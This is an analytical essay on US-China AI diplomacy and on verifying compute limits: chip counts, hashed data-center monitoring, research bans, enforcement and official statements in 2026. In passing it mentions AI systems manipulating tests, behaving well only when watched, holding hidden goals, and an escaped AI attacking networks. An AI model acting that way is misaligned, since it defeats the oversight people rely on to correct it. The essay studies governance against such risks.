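Under MIRI's draft, every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the reporting limit of 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just below the size limit could therefore do some unreported training but would struggle to produce a forbidden model.

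A government could hide far more than 16 chips. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a country has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the 1.5 percent they miss is 30,000, and running at half speed, those could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. The chips alone would draw about 21 megawatts, which is hard to hide in an empty field but easy to hide next to an aluminum smelter.

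So even a very good search would not stop a determined government from breaking MIRI's training limit, though it might keep that government from reaching superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project confined to the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion. That figure depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

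A cheat might also try to spread the work over many ordinary computers, but that looks impractical for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run across scattered sites reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialized AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

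### Checking what the chips do

Finding a data center doesn't show what it is doing. The owner will not let a rival's inspectors read its models and customers' data, and the inspectors will not take the owner's word. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this that relies on cryptography. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, develops a similar scheme in these steps:

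1. Simple devices on the cables copy all the data that the AI servers send and receive.
2. The devices turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them.
4. The owner enters that data into computers that have no connection to the outside world. They confirm that it matches the hash and run the same job again to see whether it gives the same result.
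5. The inspectors get a short answer in an agreed form, such as whether the job was training or ordinary use.

The inspectors can do this without checking every job. Suppose they test one job in 1,000 and can recognize a forbidden one. A cheat who runs 100 forbidden jobs has about a 10 percent chance of getting caught, but one who runs 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. Random checks suit the training of large models well because it involves a huge number of separate computations. Cankaya adds that inspectors need to catch a government cheating in secret only once.

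Data could still leave by routes that the hashes do not cover, such as tiny variations in the signal on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes such hidden signals. Inspectors could also cap the speed at which groups of chips exchange data, an option that MIRI's draft leaves open. A chatbot's answers are small, but chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take more than a day. Developers are working on training methods that require less communication, so the cap would need regular revision.

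Cankaya worries as much about false alarms as about missed violations. A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, because software misjudged an unusual case, or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. The agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat always blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants governments to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end by deciding whether the mismatch was an error or malicious, but nobody has yet written such a procedure.

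Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules for data center computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible, even if algorithms improved fast and rivals trained models across many small sites. New security features inside the chips would take years to design and spread, and a foreign government could not easily confirm that they contained nothing else. Devices outside the chips might take only months. Plan A allows one to two years. Cankaya's design uses mostly ordinary components, but it is still a draft, and Cankaya asks security experts to find its mistakes.

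An agreement that began tomorrow would therefore have to rely on cruder methods. MIRI's draft requires a site to shut down if its owner cannot show what its chips are doing. This is safe but disruptive, since it could mean turning off chips that hospitals and banks use. That disruption is a reason to build the verification equipment before anyone needs it, and neither country has to trust the other to start building.

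### Does a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and that inspections have historically worked when both conditions held. For example, inspectors can tell a missile silo from a grain silo, and closing the missile silo does not affect farming.

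That may describe a secret government project, which is roughly what American advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI had in mind in 2024, but not the way companies develop AI now. A company trains a general-purpose model, sells it to millions of customers and uses it to help build the next one, often with the same chips. A training run for superintelligence might differ from one for a better office assistant only in size, and nobody knows what size is dangerous.

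AI research done by AI is even harder to detect. In an intelligence recursion, much of the work would consist of running existing models that write code and plan experiments. An inspector who sees only that no training is going on could hardly tell thousands of AI researchers from thousands of AI accountants. Cankaya treats a permitted model doing forbidden work as the hardest violation to detect, and designed the scheme to record individual jobs for that reason. But the isolated computers then have to classify each job by its purpose, which is much harder than distinguishing training from use.

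MIRI's draft treaty is meant to stop development before this problem arises. MIRI writes that once somebody has trained an AI that can automate much of AI development, governments will have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which will require more invasive inspections. METR's estimate in September 2026 that AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic suggests that this point is close, if it has not already passed. Katzke and Futerman's claim has become harder to defend since they made it in December 2024, and it will become harder still with each year of delay.

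Inspectors can distinguish the very largest training runs from almost everything else because only a few companies can afford them. A narrower agreement, limited to those runs, would be relatively easy to check and would affect few businesses, but it would not stop recursive self-improvement that relied mainly on better algorithms.

### Limits that weaken with time

A fixed limit on computing becomes less strict as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to stay equally strict, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also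 come in jumps. In the research behind that estimate, the transformer, the design used in today's language models, accounts for about two years' worth of progress by itself.

For this reason MIRI would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. If the ban slowed the yearly fall in the operations needed from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the 16-chip limit would take more than ten years to shrink to one chip. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them, protect informants, and offer the researchers other jobs, as they did for Soviet weapons scientists. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that remain legal.

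But that count covers only people. If AI systems can do the research, a government does not need any of the scientists on the inspectors' list, and it avoids the risk that one of them will resign and talk to a foreign embassy. The research ban is also the part of the treaty that most resembles a police state. MIRI acknowledges this danger but argues that superintelligence in a few people's hands would be a greater threat to freedom.

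Plan A takes almost the opposite approach, requiring companies to publish their algorithms, though not the finished models, so that everyone could see a dangerous method and governments could agree to ban it. This would make a secret breakthrough in a declared laboratory less likely, but it would give every hidden project the best published methods. Neither approach would hold hardware limits in place forever, and both groups treat their plan as a way to gain time for alignment research.

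### Armies and enforcement

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that armed forces want the same abilities, such as expert hacking, that are meant to trigger a halt. They also argued that a treaty would be ineffective unless it were backed by force, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and keep going.

An army wants weapons that obey it, so it has no use for a superintelligence that nobody controls. Both governments could in principle keep AI for hacking and drones while forbidding the training runs that might lead to a system nobody can control. Harack and colleagues' results support this division. They think inspectors could eventually check compliance with rules for data centers, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons will remain hard to verify, since no army will let a rival examine its missiles.

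Military data centers would be the best place to hide a forbidden project, but checking them would bring inspectors close to real secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment. They also raise the possibility of putting data centers in sealed containers, which inspectors would check before an army moved them to a secret place. It is unknown whether generals would accept either arrangement.

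MIRI's draft treaty allows the use of force. A member accused of a violation would have five days to answer. Other members could then impose trade restrictions and visa bans or, in an emergency, launch a limited cyber or military attack that had to stop when the forbidden work stopped. Enforcement would work best against a small country facing the United States and China together. It would work less well if one of those two cheated, because the council that judges violations decides unanimously and they would at first be its only members. The other country could still act alone on credible evidence, and the treaty would then depend on the threat of sabotage much as MAIM does, though with clearer red lines.

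*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that China would put its new data centers in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country could quickly seize its rival's machines, so the owner would destroy them first. This arrangement, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, would punish a cheat without an attack on anyone's homeland, but each government would have to believe that its rival's chips would be destroyed. If the chips survived, the world would have far more computing power for a new race than it had before the agreement. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centers makes sense only if both the inspections and the destruction are reliable.

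Better inspections would also not settle what the rules should be. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in great detail how to make computing visible but has no procedure for making decisions. If both governments can see a new training method, and one thinks it dangerous while the other thinks it harmless, the plan has them talk about it and perhaps agree on a ban. If they do not agree, they know exactly what they disagree about but have no way to settle it. *Plan A by AI 2040* makes a similar point about the plan's caps on robots and chips, for which its author sees no obvious formula that both countries would accept.

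### The country in second place

A freeze suits the country that is ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it in second place permanently. They want the United States to offer a deal that would slow both countries, and to be ready to use trade to pressure China if it refuses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Chinese government values drawing level with the United States at 50, a freeze that keeps it in second place for good at 20, and continuing the race, with some chance of winning, at 30. It would accept a deal between equals but refuse the freeze. If trade pressure lowered the value of racing to 15, it would prefer even the freeze. But having joined only because of the pressure, it would have good reason to leave once the pressure stopped working. Pressure is more useful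 for getting China to negotiate than for making it accept bad terms, and a lasting deal would have to let it catch up.

The most obvious threat is to restrict China's supply of AI chips, but it weakens as China makes more of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that China's drive for a domestic supply chain began long before the American restrictions, and that Beijing had signaled it would make customers keep using Huawei's chips even when foreign ones were available. It also noted that President Trump approved chip sales in December 2025, apparently without getting anything in return. A year later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as still undecided between trading the controls away and enforcing them strictly. Goldstein and Salib's plan requires controls that work, so that the threat has force, and a government willing to lift them as its side of the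 bargain.

American pressure may also reinforce China's existing suspicions about US motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who see American calls for a slowdown as another attempt to contain China. If the United States offered to slow down first, or to accept inspections at its own data centers, China would find that harder to dismiss as containment than a threat.

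Plan A suggests that China might agree without being forced. China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement, and it has the same reasons as anyone else to fear an accident. In that case, the reluctant country would be the United States. MIRI acknowledges that its treaty would give up the American lead, and Plan A expects strong opposition from the leading American companies, which have the most power to lose.

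Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments agree on warning signs and on what each must do when they appear, rather than bargain over rank or speed. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in chip use. Development would slow or pause before a model gained a dangerous ability, and inspections would only need to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

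Though Wagman does not present them this way, such brakes would partly answer the objection about second place. The leader would reach each warning sign first and have to stop, while the follower could continue until it reached the same sign. The gap would narrow without anyone having to negotiate equal positions. The leader may therefore refuse the brakes, or may repeatedly conclude that its systems fall just short of a warning sign.

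Most of the signs are also visible only inside the laboratories. METR could give only a rough estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, and it had far better access than a Chinese inspector would have. Growth in chip use is easier to measure, so a first agreement might have to rely on it even though it is a less reliable indicator of danger.

### Sharing safety methods

Governments that cannot agree on limits might still share methods for keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues recommend this, citing the precedent of permissive action links, the locks on American nuclear weapons. Before a round of talks on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to agree on a definition of urgent safety concerns and to share research. Harack and colleagues think states could already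 verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the chance that the receiver misuses that knowledge.

Sharing the idea of a nuclear lock with the Soviet Union was an easy decision for the United States in one respect, because a lock makes a bomb harder to misuse but no more powerful. Much AI safety work also makes a model more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it less likely to do something its owner did not intend, but also makes it a better product and a better weapon. Reports of accidents, tests for deception and designs for secure sandboxes are closer to the nuclear lock, because they do little to make a model more capable.

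The locks also did not encourage anyone to build bombs, because both countries already had thousands and the fear of a stolen warhead was not what limited them. By contrast, fear of losing control may be one of the main things holding governments back from superintelligence, and methods that make losing control less likely also reduce that fear.

Roussel and colleagues' model shows how sharing safety methods could backfire. If the methods cut the risk of disaster in a race from 15 to 5 percent, two equal states would keep a mutual pause only if they thought a disaster was at least 2.9 times as bad as victory is good, up from 1.6 times without the methods. States that think a disaster is twice as bad would therefore pause without the methods and race with them. In this simple model, sharing the methods would raise the risk from zero to 5 percent.

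If the two governments are already racing, the same methods cut the danger by two-thirds. Sharing them is a mistake only if it destroys a pause that had at least a two-in-three chance of lasting. No such pause exists between the United States and China, so for now the case for sharing is strong. It would weaken if the two governments were close to a real agreement.

Governments can also choose what to share. Tests that reveal hidden goals, and honest accounts of failures like the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, are unlikely to make anyone overconfident, because they lower the risk by showing how high it is. But a technique that makes a model behave well whenever it is being watched could leave both governments wrongly believing that they had solved the problem.

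## Do the United States and China accept the argument?

Leaders in Washington and Beijing both say that people must stay in control of AI, but neither government has concluded that it should slow its own development. Their statements about "AI safety" can be misread because the term covers several dangers. The Wire China reported that American media expected President Trump and President Xi to discuss three AI topics at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Only the first concerns loss of control. A government could address the other two by keeping a person in charge of every weapon and keeping AI away from terrorists, and still train a superintelligence that nobody could correct.

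### The United States

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, better known as the AI Action Plan. Its goal is unchallenged American dominance in technology, and much of it is about building data centers faster and removing rules that slow companies down. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The plan does not suggest that winning the race could itself cause a disaster.

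The opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reported in May 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named weaponization and runaway AI as risks that needed the attention of the American and Chinese presidents.

In September the heads of the leading American AI companies went further than their government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also ease its pace, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes the pressure on them. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher at the company had estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies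 might eventually pull ahead, which would endanger national security.

Trump played down the need to slow down, telling reporters in Ireland that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The Center for American Progress quoted Bessent giving a different reason for not pausing on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

That is an argument only against pausing alone, and a government that held it sincerely would want to find out whether China would stop too. Trump instead said on the day of the Washington summit that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). According to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026), he named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecuting a company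 for breaking the law would not reverse a permanent loss of control.

By late November Trump sounded less sure. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) quotes him as saying, "It may be too super." The remark could express real worry, but Trump has not paired it with any limit on development. He also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have meant a system far beyond human ability.

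Some members of Congress accept much more of the argument. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would directly target an intelligence recursion. To become law, either ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Neither could by itself stop a Chinese project, so supporters would still have to answer Bessent's objection.

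### China

Chinese official documents have mentioned loss of control since at least 2024. In September of that year, a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a technical document that most foreign readers never saw. Its list of risks includes future systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people, which is close to premise 1.

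Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's resistance to curbs, but Xi did not propose any either. A government could support human control and still race if it believed it could do both. An official could also use the phrase to mean that the state should control what citizens do with AI.

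Two Straits Times articles from mid-September give different impressions of how worried Beijing is. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers' warnings of human extinction attracted attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, says China dismisses the American warnings as "fearmongering". It argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is misuse, in which people use AI to tear society apart. Both accounts can be right, because a government can prepare for an accident and still distrust the foreigners who warn of one, especially if it suspects, like the experts in Global Times, that American talk of a slowdown is a form of containment.

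Chinese media had already discussed superintelligence as a subject in its own right. In January the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligent AI"), a conversation between one of its commentators and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi (Peng and Zeng, 2026).

The strongest Chinese statement is an article that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met again. It describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

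Readers disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy, and some take it to be only the journal's own view. They also disagree about how to translate its term 智能爆发, which can mean the runaway process that I. J. Good described in 1965 or, more loosely, a burst of progress in AI. The looser reading weakens the article's endorsement of Good's theory but hardly affects its warning about human survival.

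The article supports the premise that people could lose control of AI and that the harm would be enormous. But it does not call for slowing down, so it does not support the conclusion that states should hold back. Still, an official in Beijing who wants to raise the subject can now cite a party journal instead of an American company. If the article signals policy, the same warning should appear in government plans, and Chinese laboratories should face rules on automated research. Neither has been reported so far.

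### Two accounts of the same meetings

After the May summit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Its spokesman said the talks were meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The September and November meetings added some detail, though the two governments emphasized different things.

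| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | A channel for AI incidents, and a call from Xi to keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and people involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should coordinate, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control |

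In September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it announced that the Super Intelligence Dialogue would next meet by November and that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. So the dialogue covers AI of every kind. Two months later, China's official record of the Shenzhen meeting still used the term "AI".

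CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel is the most useful result for a government that fears an accident. If an American AI escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick call could persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate and let the two countries work together to stop it. But Berkowitz notes that neither side has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. A government that had lost control of a system might still prefer to keep quiet. The channel also doesn't make an accident less likely. Mills quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

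After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump announced that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into a specific definition. Without a definition, it is hard to set guardrails on superintelligence.

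The Chinese record, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published on the website of the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, covers AI in one sentence. AI comes after trade, drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud among the things Xi told Trump the two countries should work on. This is a recommendation, whereas Trump described an agreement to act. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but only the American one mentions guardrails.

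The most definite commitment in November concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could prevent a war that starts with a machine's mistake, but it would not restrict civilian laboratories, where an intelligence recursion is most likely to begin. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

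BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The restrictions are a form of restraint in that they may slow Chinese development, but they do not limit American development.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. American companies and commentators developed the idea that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, and they have used the supposed Chinese threat to argue against regulation. He thinks the Chinese government has shown much more interest in using AI throughout the economy than in racing to superintelligence. He fears the story could become true, because China would have a reason to race if it believed the United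 States was racing for dominance.

Chinese policy gives some support to his view. In 2025 the government set targets for the share of the economy and society that would use AI by 2027 and 2030, which can be met with models far short of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They contrast this with American statements such as the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project and Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's argument for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

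The evidence on Chinese companies is less clear. Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025. The blogger jacquesthibs writes that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that the chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence.

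If that impression is right, it is only partly reassuring. A company that does not expect AI to go far beyond human ability has less reason to fear being second, but also less reason to be careful when it automates its own research. It could begin an intelligence recursion without believing it is in a race. Companies exaggerate their plans to attract investors and staff, so a laboratory that speaks of "self-training" may mean something modest.

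If racing means putting speed ahead of safety out of fear of a rival, public evidence suggests that the American government comes close to it. Some Chinese companies have similar ambitions, but there is little sign that fear of an American superintelligence drives Chinese government policy. A secret state project would change this assessment, as would a decision to start one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore describes the recent past and could soon be out of date.

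China also has less computing power to race with. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger more than a year. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

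The comparison covers only two sites, so it does not give the ratio between the two countries. It is also weak evidence about China's intentions, because American export controls would have produced a gap even if China were racing as hard as it could. But if China is that far behind in computing, Bessent's objection is weaker. The United States could then probably pause for some months without being overtaken, unless China stole American models or found much better algorithms.

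Each government can still treat the other as the obstacle. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes this problem. Neither government can test its suspicions until one makes the other a specific offer.

### Why governments neglect a shared danger

Even a government that believed the premises might not act on them. The political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers so often fail to treat threats to humanity as security emergencies, argued that they usually give priority to threats to the nation when the two compete. Every government has ministries whose job is to oppose rival states, but few officials have the job of protecting humanity as a whole. Leaders are therefore inclined to treat a common danger as a national one, and to ask who will control the technology rather than whether anyone should build it.

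The history of nuclear weapons is the main evidence. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and offered to give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not give up its veto over punishments for violations. Both governments could describe the bomb as a danger to civilization, but each judged the other's plan by its effect on the balance of power. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

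Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, has long argued that governments are complacent about nuclear deterrence, which he thinks is almost certain to fail eventually. Leaders can miss this because, even if they do nothing, they will probably leave office before a war happens. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of one would be about 4 percent during a president's four-year term, but about 63 percent over a century.

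Governments have sometimes cooperated against shared dangers. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the danger of nuclear war harder to ignore, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year, and treaties on proliferation and missile numbers followed. Governments also agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, helped by industry's ability to find substitutes. These cases suggest that states act when a danger is vivid or when acting requires little sacrifice. With superintelligence, neither condition may be met in time. The first vivid event could be the catastrophe itself, and a state that gives up superintelligence gives up a possible route to great wealth and power, although less capable AI could still supply a good part of the benefits.

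The nuclear comparison may also be too pessimistic. A bomb makes its owner more secure by deterring enemies, and it does not develop goals of its own. A state that loses control of a superintelligence gets no such protection. Leaders who fully believed in that danger would have a stronger selfish reason to stop than Truman or Stalin had.

National rivalry can distort how people interpret history. In the column on an AI deal with China, the writer recalls telling someone in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The writer had offered the Cold War as an example of two rivals managing a common danger, but the other person treated it as a contest that the Soviet Union had lost.

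### Is the perceived risk rising?

Roussel and colleagues cite two public statements and polling as evidence that the world is taking loss of control more seriously. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined researchers in a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2023, 43 percent of poll respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and about 60 percent supported the pause. In a later poll, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe.

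This evidence shows that many people are worried, but the polls asked different questions, so the rise from 43 to 64 percent does not measure a change in opinion. Agreeing with a statement also does not commit anyone to act on it, and the companies whose leaders signed the 2023 statement spent the next three years building more powerful models.

Behavior is a better test, because a government or company that really sees more danger should be willing to give something up. By that standard, the company slowdowns of September 2026 are the best evidence for Roussel and colleagues' claim. Amodei and Altman accepted a commercial risk and, by Amodei's account, a risk that Chinese companies would gain. But outsiders can't yet tell how much either company has slowed, and in November Anthropic still released its most capable models to date. Announcing a slowdown can also help a company's reputation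 or encourage its competitors to hold back.

The United States and China have given up little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. An incident channel and a dialogue take some diplomats' time but do not restrict training runs. Neither government has announced a limit on its own laboratories, let the other's inspectors into a data center, or announced that it is building the equipment to verify an agreement. The tighter American chip controls are at least as consistent with a fear of domination as with a fear of accidents.

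Official language changed during 2026. The American plan in July 2025 was to win the race, but by November 2026 the president was speaking of joint guardrails and the Chinese party journal *Qiushi* had discussed human survival. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, *C*, the perceived cost of losing control, has probably risen for some people in Washington and Beijing. A mutual pause, however, requires it to rise far enough among decision-makers in both countries. Bessent cited China's behavior as the reason the United States could not pause. A serious Chinese offer would show whether he meant it, and an American offer would likewise show whether China would act on the concerns in the *Qiushi* article.
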